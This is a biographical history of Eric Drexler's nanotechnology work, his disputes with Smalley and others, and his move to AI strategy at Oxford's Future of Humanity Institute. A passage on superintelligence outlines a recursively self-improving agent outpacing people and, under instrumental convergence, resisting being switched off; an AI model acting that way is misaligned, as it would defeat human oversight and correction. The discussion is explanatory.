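# Eric Drexler's Move from Nanotechnology to AI Strategy at Oxford

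## Drexler, atomically precise manufacturing and the Future of Humanity Institute

K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer. In the 1980s he set out the idea of molecular nanotechnology, which means making materials and machines by guiding individual molecules into place. Since the 2010s he has also written about advanced artificial intelligence. He took all his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), presented molecular nanotechnology to general readers. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. He has since left the institute. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and supervised Drexler's doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). Drexler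 turned the thesis into a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). By 2013, when he published *Radical Abundance*, another book for general readers, he was working at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford.

### How atomically precise manufacturing would work

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is Drexler's later name for what he had proposed in the 1980s. In January 2015 he explained it to staff of a grant-making organisation, who published their notes as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). APM, on his definition there, is a proposed technology that would turn simple, cheap chemicals into a very wide range of products in which every atom has its planned place. Large arrays of nanoscale devices would do the work, by guiding reactive molecules to the spots where they are to bond. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, a few atoms' width.)

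This guiding distinguishes the method from ordinary chemistry, in which molecules are mixed in a liquid and react according to how they happen to collide. Mixing works very well for small molecules and for long chains that grow only at one end, but badly for large, solid, irregular objects. Drexler gave the example of a chemist who wants to replace one particular hydrogen atom out of a hundred on the surface of a lumpy molecule. Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because a small molecule may react at many of the hundred sites. A machine that held the large molecule and brought the small one to the right spot would solve the problem.

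Living cells already contain machines that do part of this job. An enzyme holds small molecules together so that a bond forms between them. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, joins amino acids into a chain in the order specified by a strand of RNA, much as an old machine tool followed a punched tape. Drexler proposed machines that would combine the enzyme's bond-making with the ribosome's programmability. Unlike either, they would add pieces anywhere on the workpiece, and later versions would be made of tougher material than protein.

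The feedstock for a mature APM system consists of small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Receptors shaped to fit particular molecules sort the feedstock and pass it inwards in a known orientation. Molecular-sized belts, rollers and arms then carry each molecule along a fixed path and press it against a chosen place on the workpiece, where an ordinary chemical bond forms. Larger machines join the resulting tiny parts into blocks, still larger machines join the blocks, and so on up to objects of everyday size. Engineers in the field call this convergent assembly. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* counts ten stages in the complete system Drexler described in 1992.

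Nobody can build such a factory today. In *Engines*, Drexler proposed starting with designed proteins, which would build the tougher machines that came after them. By 2015 he had a more specific first device in mind, a kind of self-assembling 3D printer, made of biological molecules, that would work in water. Motors moving in steps of about a nanometre would position its head, which would strip protective chemical groups from selected sites on a surface. Building blocks carried by the random motion of the water could then attach at those sites. Drexler complained to Open Philanthropy that many critics had attacked him over a machine that picks molecules up and puts them down, which this device would not do.

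He saw a gradual path from there to dry machinery made of hard materials. Soft, watery systems are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, while he thought hard, dry ones were simple to design, but they cannot yet be made. He advised keeping the solvent for as long as it was useful, because water moves and turns molecules without added machinery, whereas a dry factory needs a mechanism for each movement.

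Drexler's predicted dates have not held up well so far. In 1986 he expected these developments to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, a window that closes in 2036. In 2015 he did not expect nanofactories within the next decade, though he thought a well-organised, focused effort might conceivably produce them. *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook entry by a one-time enthusiast for *Engines*, gained a postscript in July 2026 stating that molecular technology keeps improving but has turned out wet, random and chemical, and that even people Drexler inspired have moved in that direction. It also credits *Engines* with bringing about real nanotechnology sooner.

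### Assemblers, nanofactories and nanomaterials

Critics and admirers alike have often run together two different machines from Drexler's work, the assembler and the nanofactory.

In *Engines*, Drexler introduced the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that would build objects a few atoms at a time, in almost any stable structure. It could also build more assemblers. This ability to copy itself was important to his vision because a single nanoscale machine is useless for making anything large, a point Chris Phoenix also stresses in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. In 2015 Drexler allowed for devices that perform a million operations a second. If each operation placed one atom, one such device would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon. Any workable scheme therefore needs enormous numbers of machines, which assemblers could provide by copying themselves. Self-copying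 was also the basis for the book's best-known nightmare, gray goo, in which the machines escape control and consume living matter.

A nanofactory is a machine, desktop-sized or larger, containing vast arrays of nanoscale devices. Each device is fixed in place, specialised for handling particular molecules, and unable to copy itself. The factory can still be versatile because it contains many different devices and takes its instructions from a data file. It could even make the parts of another nanofactory, so self-reproduction is still possible at the level of the whole factory, which needs prepared feedstock, energy and cooling to run. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that gray goo has nothing to do with this kind of machinery.

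He also told them that APM does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, and that some critics, including the chemist Richard Smalley, had attacked him as though it did. The textual record mostly supports him, though his own wording contributed to the misunderstanding. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the phrase appears in *Engines* only as a section heading and never in *Nanosystems*, and that Drexler wrote in *Engines* that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. But that caution comes on page 246. In the first chapter, a few lines below the heading, he wrote that assemblers would let people build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist.

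Neither machine has much to do with what most people in laboratories now call nanotechnology, which usually means materials science and the fabrication of very small devices, including work on particles for coatings, thin films and ever smaller transistors. In *Engines*, Drexler distinguished bulk technology, which handles atoms in large groups, from molecular technology, which handles them one by one, and he used "nanotechnology" as another name for the molecular kind. Much of the present field is bulk technology by his definition. The older phrase "molecular nanotechnology" still refers to his programme, but only loosely, which probably explains why he preferred a new term with a definition.

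### What the two books tried to prove

Drexler asked Open Philanthropy to keep *Engines* and *Nanosystems* apart, because people sometimes take a criticism of one as a criticism of the other.

Drexler said that in *Engines* he had aimed to estimate the boundary between what is likely to be possible in the future and what is not. He considered everything that today's tools could make, then everything that those products could make, and so on through as many rounds as physics permits. He accepted a looser standard of proof in order to cover such a wide range of possibilities.

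The book's central argument rests on existing examples. Cells contain molecular machines that carry out basic mechanical functions, and parts with such functions can combine into complex machines. Chemical reactions can bond atoms in many ways, and molecular machines can direct those reactions under programmed control. Drexler concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible". He answered the objection that heat would make molecular machines too unreliable by pointing to the DNA-copying machinery in some cells, which makes fewer than one error in a hundred billion operations because enzymes proofread the copy. He answered the objection about quantum uncertainty by explaining that it blurs the positions of whole atoms very little compared with those of electrons. He also suggested that evolution may never have produced an assembler because life committed to proteins early on and could not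 shut down to retool.

Drexler's biological examples refute the claim that molecular machines are impossible in general, but they are much weaker support for the particular machines he wanted. Every working example he cited is a soft molecule that works in or around water, while he proposed stiff machines made of diamond-like material. Cells show that programmed construction with molecules is possible, but not that it is possible with those materials or that there is a way to get from soft molecular machines to stiff ones.

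Drexler tried to close that gap with *Nanosystems*. By his own account, he argued more cautiously and concretely than in *Engines*, claiming only that certain manufacturing systems, with fewer input materials and fewer uses, could work in principle. Whole chapters deal with how far heat makes a part wobble, how often a molecule ends up in the wrong place, how radiation damages the machinery and how much energy moving parts waste. The book then covers bearings, gears, pumps, motors and computers, followed by a complete manufacturing system. It ends with a route from existing chemistry, which Drexler worked out backwards from the goal.

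An appendix defends the method under the name "theoretical applied science", and Drexler and others also call it exploratory engineering. It aims to find out what a technology could do before anyone can build it. The engineer picks a design that is easy to analyse, allows generous margins for unknowns, and checks whether it would still work. If it would, later engineers with better tools should be able to do at least as well, so the result serves as a lower bound. The computer in *Nanosystems*, for example, uses sliding rods, although Drexler had written in 1986 that the fastest computers would be electronic. He chose rods because their behaviour is comparatively easy to calculate, not to predict how future computers would work.

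A lower bound of this kind does not show who will build the machine, when, or at what cost. It also holds only if the analysis has left out no effect large enough to exceed the margins, and nobody can check this by experiment until the machine can be built. The same limitation applies to any argument about technology that does not exist yet, including most arguments about superintelligent machines.

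### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at the University of Oxford in 2005 for an initial term of three years, with money from the technology author James Martin. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) after the institute closed. He calls his history neither unbiased nor complete, but it is the fullest account of how FHI worked. Bostrom gathered philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study what they called big-picture questions for human civilisation, and tried to shield them from the usual academic pressures. For its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. Their interests then shifted towards existential risk, meaning the ways humanity could die out or permanently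 lose its long-term potential, and towards the technologies that might cause this.

Exploratory engineering was one of FHI's tools for such questions, and Sandberg calls Drexler a pioneer of it. Drexler's colleagues used it to put bounds on what unbuilt technologies could do and on how fast a civilisation might spread between galaxies. Drexler had spent thirty years reasoning about machines that did not exist, which was less unusual at FHI than it would have been in a chemistry department.

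AI became a main subject at FHI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became a research project and then the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and later added a large group on AI governance. At its peak it had around 40 staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

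### Superintelligence as a single agent

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. An AI agent plans and acts toward goals in the world rather than only returning an answer. For example, a program that buys train tickets and rebooks if a train is cancelled is a simple agent, while one that only suggests a route is not. Recursive improvement is the process in which an AI improves the design of AI, and the resulting better AI continues the work.

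Around 2014, discussion at FHI was dominated by a scenario in which researchers build an agent about as good as they are at designing AI, and the agent improves its own design. The improved version is also better at designing AI, so the next improvement comes sooner or goes further. The agent may pull far ahead of people and every rival system before anyone can react. After that, a great deal depends on the agent's goals.

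This is alarming because of two theses that Sandberg says FHI helped to formalise. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine high intelligence with more or less any final goal, so an intelligent system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent designed to prove theorems and one designed to make paper clips would both do better with more resources and worse if someone switched them off. A machine could therefore be dangerous without malice if it had a carelessly specified goal and the ability to pursue it.

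Researchers at FHI had different views on this. Sandberg, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong published a paper in 2012 on "oracle" AI, an isolated system that would answer questions, and other researchers there worked on systems that keep a person in the loop. Still, in much of that work the researchers saw a powerful agent as the danger and studied how to confine it or give it better goals.

Drexler objected to an earlier step in the argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 210-page report that FHI published in 2019, he argued that in many situations people don't need an agent with its own goals to get the benefits of superintelligence, and that engineers and companies were more likely to build a growing collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. AI could then speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself.

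Drexler's AI work resembles his nanofactory. In both, he replaced a single, all-purpose machine that makes more or better versions of itself with an organised system of specialised parts. The resemblance is weak evidence that he carried the idea from one field to the other, since engineers of every kind divide work among specialised parts. It remains unclear which of his ideas did carry over from molecular machines to AI, how well they have held up there, and how his reputation affected the reception of his AI work. Sandberg calls him "the father of nanotechnology" in his history, while Smalley saw him as a man frightening children with an impossible machine.

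## The nanotechnology controversies and what they did to his standing

Smalley made that accusation in December 2003, at the end of the best-known dispute of Drexler's career. Academics had been turning Drexler down for much longer, starting at his own university.

### Resistance at MIT

Drexler wanted to write his doctoral thesis on molecular machinery, but MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve his plan of study. He took the degree through the Media Lab instead, in the School of Architecture and Planning. The historian W. Patrick McCray recounts this in *The Visioneers* (2013). The title is his word for people who imagine a sweeping technological future, do some of the engineering for it, and promote it to the public and politicians.

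One department's refusal is poor evidence about the quality of a thesis, especially one that combined chemistry, mechanical engineering and computing and didn't clearly fit any one department. *Nanosystems*, the book Drexler based on it, won the Association of American Publishers' award for the best computer science book of 1992. But chemists were best placed to judge whether his reactions would work, and he was an outsider to their field who had calculations but no experiments.

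Drexler also attracted a public following before he had a profession. About 150 people attended the Foresight Institute's first conference in October 1989, and more than half of the talks dealt with subjects such as policy and the theory of computation, according to a profile in MIT Technology Review. Simson Garfinkel, writing in Whole Earth Review (1990), referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology" and compared *Engines of Creation* to its manifesto. In 1992 Drexler explained his ideas to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* records that some people called him crazy when they first heard his ideas. In 1996 Gary Stix, a staff writer at *Scientific American*, published a highly critical article about him. So the suspicion that he led a movement of believers was well established before Smalley criticized him in print.

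### Gray goo

In *Engines*, Drexler imagined a machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, with each copy doing the same. The number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds, reaching about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. He calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw material first. In a tank of special chemicals they would run out almost at once, but gray goo could feed on ordinary living matter.

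He meant this as a warning, because he thought somebody would develop assemblers sooner or later and he wanted society to prepare. In the same chapter, he named thinking machines as another basic threat to life.

The warning reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because they might copy themselves, and he proposed that people give up some lines of research. Drexler held nearly the opposite view, that the danger made it imperative for the United States and its allies to do the research first. In 2002, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of escaped nanomachines.

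Drexler gave his fullest answer in 2004 in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper with Chris Phoenix that argued for desktop nanofactories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. He told Jim Giles, who reported on the paper in *Nature*, that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". When Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject some years later, he and Phoenix still thought runaway replicators were possible in principle. Drexler said that somebody would have to design one deliberately, and Phoenix thought it likely that somebody would eventually try. Both considered other dangers, such as cheap mass-produced weapons, more likely and more urgent.

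This is a reasonable position, but it came eighteen years after the book. By then gray goo was the only thing many people knew about Drexler's work, and it gave other scientists a reason to avoid associating with him that was unrelated to whether his machines would work.

### The exchange with Richard Smalley

Richard Smalley was a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He was a leading advocate of federal spending on nanoscale research. He said that *Engines* had drawn him into the field in 1991.

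Smalley attacked Drexler's idea in *Scientific American* in September 2001. According to the subtitle of his article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), such robots would "never" arrive. That year the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted a rebuttal, along with a reply to the Harvard chemist George Whitesides (Foresight Institute, *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*). Drexler then wrote Smalley two open letters in 2003. In the second, *Toward closure* (2003), he complained that Smalley had promised an answer within weeks and that more than two months had passed. On 1 December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the first open letter and three more letters, two by Smalley and one by Drexler, with an introduction by Baum (*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, 2003).

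#### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley's first argument was that a machine steering a chemical reaction would have to control all the atoms near the reaction site, because they influence one another. He put their number at between five and fifteen. The machine would need a manipulator, or "finger", for each atom, and since fingers are themselves made of atoms, he argued that they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. This is known as the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

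Drexler and his colleagues answered that many reactions involve only two molecules, and that a machine can fix one to a surface and attach the other to the tip of a single tool. The remaining atoms need no fingers because bonds to their neighbours already hold them in place. Some reactions would leave the atom stuck to the tool, but that does not mean all would. The ribosome joins amino acids in a programmed order without fingers, so neither problem can be a fundamental barrier to programmed molecular construction.

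They also pointed out a numerical error. Smalley had assumed that an assembler would place a billion atoms a second, but the figure in *Nanosystems* was a million. They wrote that at the higher speed, such machines would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

In his first open letter, Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that place single atoms, and that since a 1981 paper he had written about positioning reactive molecules. Smalley, replying in *Chemical & Engineering News*, welcomed this as agreement that such fingers could never work. Drexler's technical work supports his account. His popular book supports it less, because it told readers that assemblers would build things a few atoms at a time. He later called "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation. Much of the quarrel can be explained by the fact that Smalley was attacking the "nanobot" of *Engines*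 while Drexler was defending the factory of *Nanosystems*.

Smalley also tried to extend his "fingers" argument to whole molecules, on the ground that they contain even more atoms to control. This was weak, because chemists make molecules in good yield every day without holding each atom. Complete control therefore can't be a requirement, and Drexler had the stronger case on the fingers argument.

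#### Enzymes and water

In his open letter, Drexler had written that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither have nor need fingers. Smalley took this to mean that they would use something like enzymes, and agreed that such a machine could do precise chemistry. But he asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would notice and replace a damaged one. He also argued that enzymes work in water and so can't build anything that water attacks. Living things make wood and bone, but not silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry as selective as an enzyme's that worked without water, Smalley wanted him to describe it, because chemists had missed it for centuries.

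Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes or swarms of robots, to bring molecules together. He called this machine-phase chemistry. Keeping molecules apart until they are meant to react prevents most side reactions. Holding two of them in the right alignment also gives them many chances to react, because molecules vibrate more than a trillion times a second. At a million operations a second, each operation lasts a microsecond, long enough for at least a million collisions.

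Smalley had overstated his premise. Alexander Klibanov, a chemist known for his work on enzymes, had written in 1994 about the advantages of using them in organic solvents. But this correction does little to support the case for the nanofactory, because an enzyme that tolerates an organic solvent is very different from a stiff tool building diamond in a vacuum.

#### The short list

Smalley's best argument came in his last letter. Drexler had written that if a set of conditions produces the wrong product, the designer must change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley granted that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument, he wrote, that the conditions and products that work reliably would make up more than "a very, very short list".

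The many collisions also give an unwanted reaction more chances, so they do not resolve this. The wanted reaction must be much easier than every alternative, and whether it is has to be worked out for each case. The magazine did print one case from Drexler, in which a tool pushes a small carbon-bearing fragment into a strained double bond, twists through 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding the fragment, and pulls away to break the other. A general-purpose factory would need a great many such steps, each with a very low error rate.

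Smalley had the last word in the feature, and the point has stayed open since. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who was fairly optimistic about building with microscope probes, told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. That may not contradict Drexler, who does not claim an unlimited range. Experiments have yet to determine how many materials would work.

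Both men ended with bad arguments. Smalley wrote that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but that means little if few specialists had looked for faults in it. Smalley also claimed that Drexler had frightened children. As evidence, he described a visit to a Houston school district where he had read thirty essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", the best of several hundred. Nearly half the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were worried about them.

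#### Who won

No one Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the exchange had settled whether atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is feasible. A writer in The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler, arguing that no one had sustained a scientific case against him in the twelve years since he set out his ideas rigorously. *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003) concluded that Smalley had won "in the public arena", though Drexler had always been ahead in the popular one.

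The way the magazine staged the dispute is part of the explanation. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) studied the feature as a case of "boundary work", the effort to settle whose research counts as part of a field. It found that Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine for this purpose, and that the editors also used the two men. The editors turned many tangled uncertainties about nanotechnology into a dispute between two opposed camps. The physicist Richard Jones's view, for example, had no place in a contest over whether assemblers are possible. He thinks soft, biological-style machines are the promising route and doubts that anyone can get from them to Drexler's hard ones.

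Being seen as one side of a dispute with Smalley hurt Drexler. Readers who didn't know chemistry had to choose between a Nobel laureate in the subject and the chairman of an institute he had founded. Drexler also needed people to fund his idea, so Smalley, who died in October 2005, only had to make it look disreputable.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. It coordinates research funded by federal agencies, as the National Research Council explained in *A Matter of Size* (2006), and gives out no grants of its own. It defines nanotechnology by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which includes much existing chemistry, physics and electronics. Drexler had made the word famous as a name for programmable molecular construction. It became the label for this whole range of research, and he began calling his own programme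 "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it.

Drexler gave his version of events in a 2004 paper, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in a 1959 talk that machines might one day build things from individual atoms. Drexler argued that researchers and officials had used excitement about this idea to raise money. He said they had then tried to narrow the meaning of "nanotechnology" to exclude the idea, because they feared its dangers would frighten the public. The Foresight Institute's page on the dispute likewise describes Smalley's attack as an attempt to protect government funding after Joy's essay.

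Smalley openly worried about funding, but the scientific objection came before that worry. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 interview, already contains both the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections, three years before Joy's essay. Fear for the budget may explain why the attack became so public and harsh, but it does not explain why chemists doubted the idea.

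The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the cover date of the magazine that carried the Smalley exchange. Supporters of molecular manufacturing had hoped it would order a study of whether their goal was feasible. The final text, which the National Academies reproduce, orders a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to guide them. Manufacturers already relied on self-assembly. A trade newsletter quoted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* compared the study to an inquiry into whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Its writers first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers, but later called the removal of the molecular manufacturing study a farce.

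According to The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, Congress clearly wanted at least some of the Initiative's funds to go to molecular manufacturing, but virtually all of them went to more mundane research. A less personal explanation is that agencies mostly fund laboratories that can propose an experiment and report a result, which thousands of chemists and physicists could do. Drexler was asking for a coordinated engineering programme in which many teams would design parts for a common machine, and he acknowledged to Open Philanthropy that small laboratories in the molecular sciences are not organised for this. Bennett and Sarewitz, who study science policy, go further and say that nanoscale research and speculation about nanotechnology developed surprisingly independently of each other. If so, Drexler lost less money to the Initiative than he believed, because most of it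 would not have gone to his programme anyway.

The 2015 federal budget contained more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative but no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing (APM). By comparison, the Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was $814,135, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing's was $2,194.

His standing had fallen too. Ed Regis, who had written a book about nanotechnology in the 1990s, profiled Drexler for *Wired* in October 2004 under the title "The Incredible Shrinking Man". Regis presented him as the godfather of a field that had since pushed him out. Writers had begun to contrast people like him with the respectable side of the field. One, in MIT Technology Review, assured readers that Smalley's ideas were not the ravings of a trendy futurist, and mentioned Smalley's new $33 million research centre.

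### The 2006 National Academies review

Drexler had repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review, and he got something close to one despite the wording of the Act. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, appointed a committee to review the Initiative. In addition to self-assembly, the committee decided to consider whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

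Drexler put his case to the committee at a workshop in Washington in February 2005, which Keiper (2005) attended and described in *Molecules, machines and miracles*. Drexler showed an animation of a desktop nanofactory and said that it involved no nanobots, no goo and no magic. He also showed a slide of a boulder, representing the nanoparticles of mainstream research, and a pocket watch, representing the machines he had in mind. He admitted an enormous gap between existing tools and the ones he would need. When a microbiologist on the committee objected that nobody fully understands how cells work, he replied that engineers work with what is known and need not solve every mystery first.

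Don Eigler of IBM, who had spelled out his company's name with 35 xenon atoms, dismissed the whole programme as speculation and compared it to ancient Greek ideas about flying with feathers and wax. Peter Cummings of Vanderbilt University had studied random fluctuations that might make tiny machines run backwards, but he conceded that these were not a "showstopper". When a committee member asked what the panel would do with unlimited resources, only Drexler answered. He asked for better tools, demonstrations of nanoscale parts being moved and assembled, and a first machine resembling a ribosome.

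The National Research Council committee first explained in its report that self-assembly alone will not make very complicated things because it has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts. If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a product with a million joints comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, but one with ten million joints does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. A practical factory therefore needs to constrain how parts move or remove defective ones, and Drexler's designs are one proposal for doing so.

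The committee accepted that his arguments used established science and did not identify an error in his calculations. It compared his arguments to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on reaching space with rockets. But it found them hard to evaluate because many of the underlying ideas had not been demonstrated by experiment. It pointed out that modelling can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

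Drexler has treated the National Academies report as favourable. In a blog post of January 2010, which a reader's site reposted as *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), he called it the most credible study of the subject to date. The Foresight Institute put the recommendation in its headline, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Critics quote the sentence about prediction. Both sides represent the report accurately, because the committee would not vouch for the performance Drexler had calculated but thought the idea worth some experiments.

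The committee's refusal hurts Drexler's case more than he acknowledges. In *Nanosystems* he had claimed to set lower bounds on what future machines could do, and a lower bound is a kind of prediction, which the committee declined to rely on. But the committee also gave no support to Smalley's claim that the machines were impossible.

Britain's Royal Society had been harsher in a 2004 report, which found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy noted that only two of the report's pages dealt with related ideas, and that those pages relied on the magazine exchange with Smalley, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and Whitesides's opinion.

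The committee's encouragement changed little in practice. Drexler blames the slow progress that followed on the lack of agreement about feasibility, while Jones thinks it was slow mainly because the science is hard.

### Robin Hanson's critique

Smalley criticized Drexler's chemistry, but the economist Robin Hanson accepted it and objected to the conclusions Drexler drew from it. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 blog post about *Radical Abundance*, Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes and thinks little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. He agrees that vastly better manufacturing is physically possible, and that it would probably shorten supply chains, waste less material and bring the cost of most goods close to the cost of their energy, cooling and raw materials.

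Hanson complained that exploratory engineering, Drexler's method of working out what physics permits, gives almost no information about when any of it will be built. Drexler's physical conclusions are equally consistent with steady growth for another few centuries and with a slowdown that lasts for millennia. Yet in *Radical Abundance* Drexler wrote of a revolution unfolding "at Internet speeds", and worried that one country might suddenly gain an overwhelming military advantage. The only argument Hanson found for this suddenness was that a finished nanofactory would work fast. He observed that jet aircraft can circle the world quickly, but that this did not allow the first country with any industry to conquer it.

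Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines* the world had come between 10 and 30 per cent of the way, with no visible acceleration, which left one to three centuries to go. (At a constant rate those figures give roughly 60 to 240 years, so he was rounding up.) The percentages are only his impression, and he more or less admitted this by asking experts for better estimates. His underlying point does not depend on them, and Drexler's missed dates support it.

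Hanson also thought that Drexler strayed into social science without realising how little he knew about it, especially in expecting people to feel they had enough once they were much richer. For anyone who wants Drexler's advice on strategy, this charge is more damaging than Smalley's, because it would stand even if every machine in *Nanosystems* worked. One reader replied that Hanson had assumed in his timetable that human minds would do the work, and that it would be reasonable to expect faster progress in nanotechnology if sophisticated machine intelligence played a large part.

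## How he came to work on AI at Oxford

When Hanson published his critique in 2013, Drexler had been at Oxford for about two years and was still working mainly on nanotechnology. His first paper on AI safety came out in April 2015, and his long report on AI services in January 2019. By his own account, he had worried about AI since his early twenties but was very slow to write anything down, so his publication dates alone make him look like a nanotechnologist who changed subject at about sixty.

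### The record before Oxford

Drexler gave this account in a "historical note" near the start of that first paper, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He wrote that his concerns about AI risk dated from about 1977, when he began to study advanced molecular technologies, and that they centred on how to govern AI in the long term. He also recalled that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, then chair of his doctoral committee, told him that for an infant, the enormous task of learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. A machine trying to play perfect chess might likewise adopt the subgoal of turning the resources of the universe into computers. At about the same time, Drexler told Minsky about some strategies for managing AI systems that people can't trust. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but Drexler put it off.

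Drexler told the story again in a 2018 London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which shares its title with the later report. He said he had put off something important for decades.

Both accounts come from Drexler, so they count as one source, and he may have reworded the memory. People rarely spoke of "AI governance" in 1977. The chess example also illustrates the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom had set out in a 2012 paper and again in *Superintelligence*, published the year before Drexler wrote his note, so Drexler may have adjusted his account of the conversation to fit the later theory. Still, nothing in the record contradicts him.

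*Engines of Creation* is better evidence because it dates from 1986. Drexler gave AI its own chapter, much of it about machines that would take over engineering design, and elsewhere in the book he named thinking machines as a threat to life. So he was writing about AI and its dangers 25 years before he came to Oxford, and about four years before the conversations with Minsky. Only Drexler's own account supports the 1977 date. McCray (2013), in *The Once & Future Nano King*, also puts the start of his interest in molecular engineering in the late 1970s, but that does not show whether he was already worried about AI.

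### Arrival in 2011

Before he moved to Oxford, Drexler led a technology roadmap for "productive nanosystems" at the Battelle Memorial Institute, with support from several US national laboratories. He mentions this work in *About the Author*, his own short biography.

Drexler was in Oxford by 10 November 2011, when he gave a public lecture at the university's Examination Schools. Oxford Martin School's *Exploring a timeless landscape* (2011), which announced the lecture, gives his title as Academic Visitor to the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. The Martin School, which funds research across disciplines at Oxford, had set up the programme that year with Bostrom as its director. Its members were to look thirty to fifty years ahead. According to Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, they included specialists in AI, nanotechnology,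 genomics, economics and moral philosophy.

Sandberg writes that Drexler joined FHI in 2011. This hardly conflicts with the title on the announcement, because Bostrom ran both FHI and the programme. FHI also got its second large round of money from the Martin School through the programme, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014.

Drexler's lecture was the programme's first, and he devoted it to APM. He began from the premise that physics determines what technology could ever do, so its potential has been the same throughout history. He used the term "possibility space" for what lies between those physical limits and the machines people have already built. He gave the ribosome as an example of atomically precise fabrication, and said that materials 100 times stronger than steel and desktop computers with a billion processors might follow. The audience included professors of condensed matter physics,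 biochemistry and electronics. They asked him about routes to such machinery, its effect on jobs and its dangers, according to Oxford Martin School's *The next technological revolution?* (2011). Neither that write-up nor the announcement mentions AI.

FHI was turning to AI in the same year. In January 2011 it held its first conference explicitly on the subject, where attendees could read an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* and hear Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. So Drexler joined a group that was about to make AI its main focus, though he seems to have come to work on something else.

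His public work hardly changed for three years. In May 2012 he discussed the limits of technological progress at a seminar with Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch. He published *Radical Abundance* in 2013, and was still an Academic Visitor when he spoke about it at the Martin School in January 2014 (Oxford Martin School, *Radical abundance*, 2014).

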